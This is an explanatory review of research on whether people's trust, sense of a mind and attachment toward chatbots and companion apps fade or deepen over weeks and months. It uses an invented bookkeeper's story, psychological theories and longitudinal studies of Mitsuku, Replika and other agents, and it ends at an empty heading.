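# Does human-like trust in conversational AI fade or deepen over months of use?

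## What does it mean for trust in a conversational agent to fade or deepen?

A conversational agent is software that people talk or write to in ordinary language, such as a chatbot, a companion app, a voice assistant like Amazon's Alexa, or a general AI assistant like ChatGPT. People often treat these programs somewhat as they treat each other, thanking them, telling them secrets and believing what they say. Researchers have studied this mostly over short periods and know much less about what happens once the agent is familiar. Learning this requires longitudinal studies, which measure the same people over time.

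"Trust" is an awkward word for what those studies measure because it covers several different things. Ruth, an invented user, keeps the books for a few small firms and has just installed a general assistant.

On day 1, Ruth asks the agent about a sales-tax rule and then, on a whim, about a quarrel with her sister. She types "please". The replies charm her, and she feels that something on the other side is paying attention. Before she uses the tax answer, she looks up the rule on the government's website.

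By week 4, the assistant has mostly lost its charm for the user. She can guess roughly what a reply will be like before it arrives, and she has stopped typing "please". But she has told the assistant things about her sister that she hasn't told any of her friends, and she now checks perhaps half of its tax answers.

At month 6, Ruth would describe the assistant as a program, and a slightly dull one. She opens it twenty times a day and pastes its figures into clients' returns without checking them. When the service goes down one afternoon, she is unsettled until it comes back, and she doesn't think to call the colleague she used to ask.

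It is unclear whether her trust has faded or deepened. She enjoys the agent less and is less inclined to believe it has a mind, but she is more confident in its answers. She also relies on those answers more, possibly more than her confidence justifies. Even knowing her whole story, we can't easily say how close she feels to the agent, because she confides in it and misses it when it is gone, but also finds it boring.

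### The things that can change

Ruth's sense on the first evening that something was paying attention is *anthropomorphism*, attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or a mind to something that is not human. Her "please" is a *social response*, treating a machine by the rules people use with each other, whether or not one believes it has a mind. Many people thank a voice assistant out of habit even though they are certain it has no mind. So if someone becomes less polite, that is weak evidence that they have stopped seeing a mind in the machine, and even weaker evidence that they trust it less.

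Trust is an attitude with a cognitive and an affective part. *Cognitive trust* is confidence that the agent is competent and its answers are right, as when Ruth assumes the tax rate it gives her is current. *Affective trust* is feeling safe with the agent and believing it is on one's side, as when she writes to it about her sister because she expects no gossip or reproach. *Reliance* is behaviour, namely acting on what the agent says, as when Ruth pastes its figure into a tax return. Trust and reliance usually go together, but with a deadline an hour away she may well paste in a figure she doubts.

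*Trust calibration* is the match between how far a person relies on an agent and how often it is right. Suppose an assistant answers nine in ten tax questions correctly. Ruth relies on it slightly too much if she accepts every answer, and too little if she rejects half of them. Fading or deepening trust is therefore not good or bad in itself. Growing reliance is desirable when the assistant has become more accurate, for example. Calibration can also get worse without any change in Ruth's habits, such as when she starts asking a kind of question that the assistant handles badly.

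Two terms help describe the early weeks. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The little joke at the end of a reply makes Ruth smile on the first evening, but by week 4 she barely notices it. A *novelty effect* is extra interest or liking that exists only because something is new. It leads Ruth to ask a dozen silly questions on the first weekend to see what will happen. Anyone who stops measuring early will mistake that extra liking for lasting appeal.

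*Attachment* is a bond that leads a person to seek the agent out, confide in it and feel distress at losing it. Ruth's bad afternoon during the outage is a sign of attachment, though researchers measure it in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Dependence* is use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that replaces other sources of help or company. Ruth no longer rings her colleague, which is evidence of dependence. Either can occur without the other, as when a person depends heavily on an assistant they feel nothing for.

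Real users also report these strands of trust at different rates, which a single trust score would hide. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice, but only 46% put complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they get from it. The survey also found that 36% thought AI cares about their well-being, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

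### Four courses over time

Psychologists who study habit and addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other, which adds a possible course besides fading or deepening.

| Course | Repeated questionnaires | Usage logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything fades | Enjoyment, closeness and confidence all drift down | Shorter sessions, longer gaps, fewer greetings, and in the end silence |
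| Everything deepens | All of them climb, along with sadness at the thought of losing the agent | More sessions, more personal subjects, fewer requests for sources or second answers |
| Liking falls while wanting rises | Enjoyment drops while sadness at stopping grows | Sessions hold steady or increase, with a quick return after any break |
| Early change, then level | A shift in the first days or weeks and flat lines afterwards | A burst of trying things out, then a settled rhythm |

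Real data will seldom look this clean. One person can change in different ways at once, as when Ruth's enjoyment faded while her confidence deepened. People also differ, and if trust rises in half of them and falls in the other half, the average can stay flat even though everyone's trust has changed.

Dropout is the more misleading problem. Suppose ten people start out rating their closeness to a chatbot at 60 out of 100. Five climb to 70. The other five sink to 30, lose interest and stop answering the questionnaire. The average among those still answering is 70, so the study seems to show deepening, although the average for all ten has fallen to 50. Usage logs help because they show which users have left.

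Usage logs don't record why people use a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Someone who finds the software tedious but needs it for their job will have logs much like those of someone who has come to like it less and crave it more. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask users about their motives.

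Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking and wanting separately in a four-week British trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To measure liking, they had participants rate the model after each conversation on sliders from "dislike" to "like" and from "boring" to "engaging". The main measure of wanting was how far participants agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Other weekly items covered feeling understood and being comfortable sharing personal thoughts. The trial's measure of reliance combined two items, having acted on the AI's advice and wishing one could talk to it between sessions, but only the first is reliance in the strict sense. Attendance could not have been used to measure wanting, since the researchers paid people to talk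 to the model every weekday.

The fourth course is easy to miss because the early change may be over before anyone measures it. Kirk and colleagues also had participants rate the AI on a scale from tool to friend at the end of each week. People who talked to warmer versions of the model placed it nearer to "friend", and the ratings showed no significant trend over the month. Participants gave the first rating after five conversations, so any change had already happened by then, perhaps within the first conversation.

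### Why a single session cannot choose between them

An experiment in which each person meets the agent once produces one rating per person, and that rating is consistent with all four courses. If Ruth rates her enjoyment at 80 on the first evening, her later ratings may fall, rise or stay at 80. Part of the 80 is probably a novelty effect, but nobody can tell how much without a second rating.

Some of the responses take time to form. Few people will miss a program after twenty minutes, and nobody can have learned by then how often it is wrong. Beliefs can also take time to change. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversation with a warm, friendly model made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI systems really are conscious, while people who had only one session showed no such shift a month later.

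The spacing of exchanges matters as well as their number. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but may point to a person at higher risk if it is spread over ten weekly conversations, even though the amount of text is about the same.

Surveying everyone on one date and comparing heavy, long-standing users with light or recent ones cannot show whether use changed their feelings. Rainie and Husser (2026) provide such a comparison for the Elon respondents in the full tables for *The Rise of AI Companions*. Among those who use AI most, 29% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, compared with 11% of those who use it least. The heavy users had also been using AI longer, with 77% having interacted with it for a year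 or more, compared with 43% of the light users. Use may have led to the friendship, or the people who took to AI at once may have kept going while the rest drifted off, without anyone's feelings changing. Either explanation would fit these figures. The comparison is also limited because people who started three years ago started with different software.

Asking people to look back is not a reliable way to measure whether their trust has changed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of American users of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, say they are growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. But nobody measured these users at the start, so their answers could reflect either growing use or growing worry about use.

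### How many people this concerns

Repeated chatbot use is now common. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 24% used chatbots daily: 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). Another 25% used them less often, and 51% did not use them. Daily use was higher among adults under 50, at 31% of those under 30 and 34% of those aged 30 to 49, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those 65 and older (Pew Research Center, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, 2026). About a third of adults also have a smart speaker at home.

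Rainie and Anderson report much higher overall use than Pew, with 65% of US adults in a single week of May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. Growth can explain only a little of the difference, because at the rate they measured, use would have risen two or three points in the three months between the Pew survey and theirs. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain most of the rest, and Pew's figure is the more cautious one to use.

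Use for company or comfort is rarer, and estimates vary widely with the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support. The Elon pollsters counted 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" over six months, but their definition includes roleplay, advice on personal matters and amusement. Since 25% of Pew's respondents use chatbots for fun or entertainment, amusement alone could account for most of the gap.

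In Britain, 33% of the adults whom Kirk and colleagues recruited in 2025 had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT for this, and only 5% had used a product built for companionship. The participants had signed up for paid online studies, so the true national figures may be lower. Young people report more use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of the more than 16,000 young people Gallup surveyed in several countries said they had an AI companion. Among American adults, probably about one in ten have sought emotional support from a chatbot, and a few in a hundred do so daily.

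Most studies labelled "long-term" last only three to five weeks, and very few reach a year. Of the five controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues give as examples, two lasted three weeks, two lasted four and one lasted twelve. Long studies are hard to run because participants drop out, and companies with years of real conversations mostly keep them private. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) describes the same problem in the wider field, where most studies cover hours or weeks of a habit that develops over months or years.

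Among the Elon respondents, 34% had been interacting with AI for less than a year, 48% for one to two years, and 17% for three or more. The question was about AI in general, so these figures don't show how long particular friendships had lasted, but most of these people had already been using AI for several times as long as a typical study lasts. A study of typical length would have stopped following Ruth at about week 4, when she was still checking half of the answers.

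## Why might familiarity weaken social responses, and why might it strengthen them?

By week 4 Ruth found her assistant duller but was telling it more, and psychologists have theories that would explain either change. These theories come from research on friendship, laboratory rats and the desktop computers of the 1990s, not on general AI assistants, and they rest on different ideas of what "familiar" means. A thing can be familiar because a person has met it many times, can predict it, or knows it as one knows a friend, or because everybody else has one too. Much of the disagreement about month 6 comes from these different meanings.

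### Politeness without thought

One influential theory of how people treat computers, known as "computers are social actors" (CASA), gives familiarity no role. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford began showing that people follow social rules with computers. According to CASA, the human brain evolved when anything that behaved socially was alive, and usually human, so a cue such as praise sets off the ordinary human response before the user has considered where the cue came from. Nass and Moon, in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), called these responses "mindless". People apply a script, meaning a remembered sequence of moves such as greeting, request and thanks, and ignore the signs that it doesn't fit a computer. They have practised politeness so often that they can be polite to a computer without believing it has feelings.

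If this is right, experience with an assistant should not change people's social responses to it. Reeves and Nass (1996) wrote that the effect applies to everyone and that "thinking will not make it go away". Nass's *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992) had already reported it in people who knew computers well. Ruth should then be about as polite at month 6 as on day 1, as long as the assistant keeps giving the same cues.

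Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating a well-known 1994 experiment. A desktop computer presented 20 facts about American culture and gave a 12-question test. It then told every participant that they had 8 answers right and displayed praise for its own teaching. Some participants rated the session on the same computer, and the rest used an identical one in the next room. People tend to judge a teacher more kindly to the teacher's face, and in 1994 they did the same with the computer. Their ratings averaged 5.6 when entered on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when entered on the other. Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, both averages were 5.7.

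Heyselaar argues that the effect applies only to "emergent" technology. The participants in 1994 used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a machine that taught and gave praise was still new to them, as it no longer was by 2022. She suggests that chatbots and robots could likewise stop prompting social responses, possibly within a generation.

The experiment supports that explanation only weakly, because it compares two sets of people almost thirty years apart rather than following the same people as they became more familiar with the technology. The original study also had only ten people in each group, and a large difference between such small groups often shrinks when the study is repeated with more people. Another classic effect had already proved hard to repeat. *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) found among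 54 people that a computer's helpfulness did not predict how many favours they did for it in return.

In 2022, both groups' scores were close to the polite rating of 1994, although one might expect both to give the franker rating if politeness had vanished. Heyselaar raises the possibility that people now assume all computers share data and so were polite on both machines. Her data don't exclude this explanation, but it remains a guess because ratings from different decades and countries aren't really comparable.

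"Emergent" is also hard to define. Heyselaar counts robots as novel in 2016, when a study found social responses to them, and as no longer novel in 2021, when another did not. She counts a text chatbot as old technology in 2003. Without a separate measure of novelty, it is too easy to decide which technologies were emergent by looking at the studies' results. Researchers still disagree about whether today's machines are emergent. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in 2026, treats chatbots as still emerging and therefore expects the classic effect to hold for them. *One size fits all?*, also from 2026, found that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans, and suggests that robots may no longer be emergent. It is hard to see how ChatGPT could still be "emerging" for someone who has opened it every day for a year, unless the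 term refers to how new the technology is to society.

### The need to explain an unpredictable thing

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo offered a more detailed account in *On seeing human* (2007). Their theory explains anthropomorphism, which is what people believe or imagine, whereas Nass's framework is about how people behave. It has three factors: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, the wish to understand and predict what is around us ("effectance" motivation), and the desire for company.

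On the effectance account, when people can't explain a thing's behaviour, they use the model they know best, which is a person with intentions and feelings. The more they need to predict the thing, the more they rely on that model. As they learn how it behaves, they can predict it from that knowledge and need the human model less. Waytz (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds as the driver expects and starts to seem wilful when it stalls or lurches.

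*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes five studies that support this. In one, people credited their computers with more of a mind the more often the computers malfunctioned. In three others, participants attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. In the last, participants paid to predict a robot's behaviour saw it as more human than unpaid participants did.

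The theory predicts that anthropomorphism will decline by month 1, as users learn how the agent behaves, and decline further by month 6. But this depends on the agent becoming predictable, which time alone doesn't guarantee. The people with faulty computers, for example, were rating their own machines, which they had presumably used for a while. Ruth may know how her assistant will phrase a reply but not which of its tax answers will be wrong. Her living depends on those answers, so, like the paid participants, she has a strong reason to predict the assistant's behavior. An assistant's errors could therefore sustain the impression that it has a mind while lowering confidence in its answers, so that anthropomorphism and cognitive trust move in opposite directions.

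Most of these experiments compared a predictable thing with an unpredictable one at a single time. None tested familiarity by following people as one thing became predictable to them. Waytz lists as an open question whether people see less mind in a thing once their need for mastery is satisfied. When participants wrote about shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock and a robot, they felt they understood the ones they described in human terms better than the ones they described objectively. A user who thinks "it's being stubborn today" may likewise find this a satisfying explanation and keep it even after the AI becomes familiar.

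The desire for company is different, because getting to know an agent doesn't remove it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked people on day 1 how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. Some of them then chatted with Replika, a companion app, for 21 days. In this group, people who had wanted company more saw the chatbot as more human on days 7, 14 and 21, with correlations of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.38 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The link showed no sign of weakening over the three weeks, though with only 78 people in the group, the differences between the three correlations mean little.

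Loneliness on day 1 predicted nothing, perhaps because people who have been lonely for a long time can grow distrustful and stop looking for company. Using the chatbot did not seem to reduce the desire for company. On days 7 and 14, chatbot users wanted company more than the control group, who had played word games, but by day 21 the groups no longer differed.

Together, these factors predict that average anthropomorphism should drop while differences between users widen. By month 6, the users who still see the AI as a person should mainly be those who wanted company.

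### How repeated contact could build closeness

Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory in 1973 to explain how strangers become friends. They pictured a person as an onion, with tastes and opinions in the outer layers and fears and secrets further in. One person reveals something minor and the other responds well, perhaps with a disclosure of their own. Both feel a little closer, so they share more, and more deeply. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop. Altman and Taylor expected people to move quickly through the outer layers and more slowly after that, and to retreat if the relationship's drawbacks came to outweigh its rewards. Applied to an agent, the theory predicts that closeness will rise rapidly during month 1 and be higher, but growing more slowly, at month 6. Several chatbot studies have used the theory,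 and Guingrich and Graziano take from this work an estimate that a relationship needs about a week of regular contact to form.

But the loop needs two people. When Ruth tells the assistant about her sister, it has no sister or secret of its own to tell her about in return. In *Relationship Development with Humanoid Social Robots*, Fox and Gambino question the common assumption that theories of human relationships apply to robots. An experiment on "media inequality" by Schechtman and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Participants held a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but the experimenters told some of them that a person in the next room was answering. Those who believed this did many more of the things that people do to establish a relationship. If users do fewer of these things with something they know is software, the loop should run more slowly.

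On the other hand, people may reveal a lot to an agent in the first week without feeling close to it. Hwang and colleagues note that users tell agents very personal things that they would not share with other people, and that users needn't worry about annoying an agent or being judged by it. Between people, sharing a secret is good evidence of closeness because the listener could gossip or think less of the speaker. That risk seems much smaller with an agent, so researchers who measure attachment by counting disclosures could mistake users' lack of fear for attachment.

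Repeated exposure can increase liking even without disclosure. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some of them up to 25 times. People generally preferred the ones they had seen more often, which is called the *mere exposure* effect. One explanation is that things come to feel safe when people encounter them repeatedly without harm. Another is that familiar things are easier to process, and people experience that ease as liking.

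Mere exposure theory predicts that liking will grow at first, but probably not for long. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments found that the effect was strongest at around ten to twenty exposures and that boredom weakened it. Someone who opens an assistant twenty times a day would reach that number on the first day. Conversations are far richer than the nonsense words used in some of the experiments, so the effect may well take weeks to peak. Still, the theory gives little reason to expect liking to be higher at month 6 than at month 1, and it doesn't predict whether a person will believe the agent's answers.

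### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

The distinction between liking and wanting comes from experiments that the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson began in the 1980s. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in rats' brains. The rats no longer wanted food. They stopped seeking it and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still liked sugar, and licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths.

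In 1993 Robinson and Berridge explained addiction as a craving that grows with repeated use, even though the pleasure doesn't grow and may fall. Drug users learn to associate cues, such as a place or a time of day, with the drug. Repeated doses make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, so they set off stronger cravings. For a conversational agent, the cues would be a notification, an idle minute or the end of an argument. In month 1 a user would enjoy the app slightly less but feel a stronger pull towards it, and by month 6 they might open it constantly and get little pleasure from it.

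This matches one reading of Ruth's behaviour, but of the explanations here it extrapolates furthest from the evidence. The best evidence for growing sensitivity comes from drugs, which act directly on the brain in a way that conversation doesn't, and scientists still disagree about how far the idea extends to gambling or food. Ruth's job or an automatic habit could explain her frequent use just as well. If she craved the assistant, she would feel some discomfort when she couldn't use it, or an urge to use it against her own judgement.

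### A separate script for machines

Each theory so far describes a response that gets stronger, gets weaker or stays the same. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argue in *Building a Stronger CASA* that the response may instead change in kind. They keep Nass and Moon's idea that people follow scripts without thinking, but drop the assumption that the scripts must come from dealings with humans. When people first meet a talking machine, the human script is the only one they have. After many similar encounters, they learn what the machine can do and that it has no feelings to hurt, and they form a script for machines, which they then follow as automatically as the old one.

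On day 1 Ruth greets the assistant, makes her request and thanks it. By month 6 she pastes in a question, corrects the reply with one blunt word and pastes the result into a return. It would be rude to treat a colleague this way, but it has become her normal way of using the assistant. If the theory is right, her behaviour should shift during month 1 as the script forms and be routine by month 6. Gambino and colleagues add that we could later apply scripts learned with machines to people, and so begin to treat people like computers.

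The theory gives little indication of which way the responses will shift. Gambino and colleagues cite as support both a study in which trust in a smartphone agent was absent at first and developed over two months, and one in which children's social responses to robots declined. Almost any change that eventually settles would fit the theory. A sharper prediction is that someone with an established script will carry it over to a new agent. Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of companion apps talk once a week to a generic chatbot, and from the third week the users' views of it moved towards their views of their own companions. The users may have been reusing a script, but someone inclined to attribute minds to things would also rate both agents alike.

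### Testing the theories against each other

*Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) reports one of the few experiments long enough to distinguish between some of these predictions. In it, 25 people recorded their exercise daily for 40 days, either with an animated character that conversed with them or through plain text. With both, people were more likely to start a session when they had exercised more, much as they might prefer to see a coach after a good week. This tendency grew over time with the character and shrank with the text.

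Responses moved in both directions over the same forty days, which is hard to reconcile with either the claim that mindless responses never change or the claim that they wear off as novelty does. Three-factor theory fits the result better, since an animated face keeps reminding people of humans and a line of text doesn't. The script theory can also explain the result if people have one script for characters and another for forms. With only 25 people, the study mainly shows that familiarity needn't have a single effect.

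Lasting politeness would be poor evidence of trust, since it can be mere habit. In the 1994 experiment, polite participants even thought less of the lesson than they told the computer. Politeness can also be a sign of distance. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued in the 1980s that people choose their words more carefully with strangers than with friends. Ruth may therefore have dropped "please" because she came to see the AI as a mere tool, or because she came to feel at ease with it. Politeness would count as a sign of trust only if it predicted other behavior, such as confiding more or checking fewer answers.

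It is also unclear whether people can habituate to a modern assistant, because habituation needs repetition and a language model rarely gives the same reply twice. But habituation spreads to similar stimuli, which Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed among its standard features in 1966. An assistant's manner varies far less than its wording. The opening compliment, the tidy list and the offer of further help keep recurring, and Ruth could predict them by week 4. She has probably habituated to the manner, while the content stays fresh because her questions keep changing.

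Memory complicates this further because it keeps later conversations from simply repeating earlier ones. An assistant that brings up Ruth's sister's birthday at month 6 could not have done so on day 1. Memory also provides some of the conditions for closeness in social penetration theory, because what Ruth has told the assistant can shape what it tells her. People could thus grow bored with an agent's style while feeling closer to it, and an agent with an entirely predictable tone could still surprise them with its mistakes.

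Few of the theorists gave a timetable, so the months below are approximate.

| Theory | Around month 1 | Around month 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mindless social responses | As polite as on day 1 | No change |
| Heyselaar's emergent-technology account | Weaker social responses if the agent already feels ordinary | Weaker still, perhaps gone |
| Three-factor theory | Less sense of a mind as the agent becomes predictable | Low on average, but higher among people who want company or whose agent is erratic |
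| Social penetration | Disclosure and closeness rise fast | Closer than at month 1, rising slowly |
| Mere exposure | More liking | Level, or lower if the user is bored |
| Liking and wanting | Enjoyment slips while cues pull harder | Little enjoyment, frequent use, discomfort at stopping |
| Human-media scripts | Human manners give way to machine routines | A settled routine, which the user carries over to new agents |

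## Do people grow closer to chatbots and companion apps over weeks and months?

People should grow closer to an agent over the first months if social penetration theory is right, but cool within weeks if novelty explains most of the early appeal. In 2021, two research groups published conflicting evidence, one from a study using a scripted chatbot and the other from interviews with users of a companion app.

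### Mitsuku and Replika

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis studied whether people can become friends with a chatbot. They had 118 participants each chat with Mitsuku for five minutes, seven times over three weeks. Most participants were students, according to Tilburg University, where both researchers worked. Mitsuku, which had repeatedly won the Loebner Prize for humanlike chatbots, matched each message to the best-fitting of many patterns written by its developer and gave the reply attached to that pattern. After every chat, participants rated how much they liked Mitsuku as company, how much they had told it, how intimate the conversation felt and how much empathy the chatbot showed.

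The ratings fell as the chats went on, and by the end participants did not see Mitsuku as a friend. Croes and Antheunis also found a novelty effect after the first chat. Once people could predict the replies, they enjoyed the conversations less.

Participants rated each chat as it happened, so faulty memory can't explain the decline. But the seven five-minute chats totaled only 35 minutes, which Ruth might spend with her assistant in two days. The experiment also required participants to talk to Mitsuku, whether or not they wanted company.

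The other group, Norwegian researchers led by Marita Skjuve, interviewed 18 people who had become friends with Replika. Most of these friendships began superficially, out of curiosity. As the users came to trust Replika, they told it more, and the conversations became more emotional. Once the friendship was stable, some talked to it less often but still valued it, so a drop in use doesn't necessarily mean that people feel less close to the app. The interviews can show how such friendships develop but not how common they are, because all 18 people had befriended the app.

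Skjuve and her colleagues then followed 25 newer users for 12 weeks, interviewing them about every four weeks. They reported in 2022 that most of the relationships had grown gradually, much as social penetration theory predicts. But the pace varied a great deal. People began confiding at different points, and their relationships developed differently afterwards. People seemed to grow closer to Replika because it could take part in many kinds of activity and met a need for contact or for reflection on their own lives.

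In a 2023 report, the same group used questionnaires every two weeks to study what 28 users talked about with Replika. Topics included feelings, philosophy and the day's events, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. Some users found it intimate to talk about ordinary activities or play out a fantasy. This fits poorly with the onion image of relationships, in which people grow closer by moving past everyday subjects to secrets.

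The Norwegian studies covered a later stage of use than the Dutch one. Skjuve's group counted anyone who had used Replika for up to eight weeks as a new user, so some of them had already used it for longer than the period Croes and Antheunis measured. Anyone who got bored in the first two weeks probably wasn't available to interview.

### Boredom with a friendly coach

In 2005 Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard published a month-long trial of Laura, an animated exercise coach, in which they asked 101 people to use an exercise program every day. Some had a version of Laura that made small talk, offered sympathy and referred back to earlier conversations, while others had a version that only gave exercise advice.

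After four weeks, people who used the sociable version of Laura liked, respected and trusted it more than people who used the other version, and were keener to continue. So its friendliness still had an effect when any novelty should have largely worn off. But this doesn't show that anyone grew closer to Laura, because liking could have fallen for both versions during the month and simply fallen less for the sociable one.

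Several participants complained that Laura's dialogue had become repetitive and that this made them less motivated to continue. Bickmore, Daniel Schulman and Langxuan Yin studied the problem in experiments published in 2010. In one, users whose coach had more varied dialogue kept using it more than users whose coach repeated itself. In another, the coach told stories either as its own life history or as someone else's. Users came back more often when the coach presented the stories as its own.

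These results suggest that people got bored more because the agents had too little material than because they were machines. A scripted agent will always have this problem, because its writers can produce only so many greetings and anecdotes. A language model generates a new reply each time, so if repetition was the main obstacle, people should find it easier to stay interested in one and perhaps grow closer to it.

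### Three weeks of Replika by assignment

The trial by Guingrich and Graziano is a good test of this because its 183 participants were randomly assigned to use Replika or play word games. They had to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task and send screenshots as proof. The 155 people who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Those in the Replika group therefore spent over three hours with it in total, about six times as long as Croes and Antheunis's participants spent with Mitsuku.

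On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about how human the chatbot seemed, such as whether it could feel pain, plan its actions or be aware of them. Guingrich and Graziano report how these answers related to other measures on each date, but not whether the average rose or fell. The link between wanting company and finding Replika human was steady, but that could be true whether everyone's ratings rose, fell or stayed the same. The trial therefore doesn't show whether Replika came to seem more or less human over the three weeks.

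Some of the differences between participants existed before the first chat. In the more conservative of two statistical models, participants' day 1 answers explained about a third of the variation in how much they anthropomorphised Replika. Those who already believed that AI can plan and act, or who had a favourable view of it, were more likely to find Replika humanlike. Interviewing only the keenest users on day 21 might therefore make these impressions look like the result of three weeks of conversation.

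Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether anthropomorphism could explain why the chatbot seemed to affect some people's social lives more than others'. They used a mediation analysis, which checks whether one factor is linked to another through a third. People who wanted company more on day 1 found Replika more human (a coefficient of 0.54), and people who found it more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with friends and family (0.30). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.16, a little over half of the total link of 0.29 between wanting company and reporting an effect. In the word-game group, the link between wanting company and anthropomorphism was close to zero.

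People who found Replika more human tended to rate its effect on them as more helpful. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.61 on day 7, 0.67 on day 14 and 0.71 on day 21. But participants gave both ratings in the same surveys, so someone who enjoyed Replika might have scored it highly on both. Their scores on a separate 18-item questionnaire about social health showed no link with how human they found Replika. The analysis is therefore better evidence of what people believed Replika did for them than of its actual effects.

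Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group reported what they had done since, when nobody was paying them to continue. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had used the app again and six (9%) still did. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had played again and 26 (40%) still did. The word games set a high standard, since the *New York Times* publishes new puzzles every day and many people play them habitually. But even without this comparison, if three weeks of daily conversation had usually created a bond, more people would presumably have gone back to Replika.

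According to Guingrich and Graziano, another 2025 trial, by Chandra and colleagues, did find that people became more attached to a chatbot, though not more dependent on it. The 89 participants used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, choosing from a list of personal subjects such as struggles in a close relationship. Replika users in the Princeton trial could talk about anything, but Guingrich and Graziano had asked them not to share sensitive information, which may have limited the kind of conversation that builds closeness.

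### What "converged by week 3" means

Hwang and colleagues studied 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, a companion app with many chatbot characters. In four weekly sessions, the users talked to a generic chatbot called "Study Bot", which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its instructions said little more than that it was an AI companion and should listen, respond and keep its replies short. From the second week, it had a record of the earlier conversations. The main finding was that users' views of Study Bot and of their own companions had "converged" by the third week, which could be taken to mean that users grew close to a new chatbot in three conversations.

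Hwang and colleagues used "convergence" in a narrower sense, to mean that the gap between people's ratings of Study Bot and of their own companion widened at first and then began to shrink, even if the ratings never became equal. They calculated this gap for each person on 22 ratings, most of them on seven-point scales, and fitted a curve to the gaps over time. Sixteen of the 22 ratings showed this pattern, with the gap usually beginning to shrink between the second and third weeks.

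The table gives the estimated gap for five of the ratings. A larger number means people rated their own companion further above Study Bot.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Feeling of being with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Sense that the agent is irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
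| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The gap in the feeling of friendship was slightly larger at the end than at the beginning, but most of the change was a dip in week 2 followed by a recovery. Study Bot's average friendship rating fell from 4.28 in week 1 to 3.86 in week 2, then rose to 4.18 in week 4, so whether closeness seems to fade or grow depends on which weeks are compared. The recovery may look stronger than it was, because less engaged people had been more likely to leave, and only 84 people remained by week 4.

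Depth of disclosure is the best evidence in the table that people were opening up. Its gap nearly halved over the month, and its average rating for Study Bot rose from 3.81 to 4.17. Hwang and colleagues still list it among the ratings that did not converge, because they tested for a bend and its path was close to a straight line.

Hwang and colleagues also extended their curves beyond the data and estimated that most of the remaining gaps would close after two to four more conversations. This forecast is weak because the type of curve they used must keep rising faster once it turns upwards, whatever people go on to feel. Their results suggest that interest in a plain chatbot can recover from an early drop among people used to AI companions, but they don't show that four conversations can produce the relationship those people already had with their companions.

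### Companionship after a year

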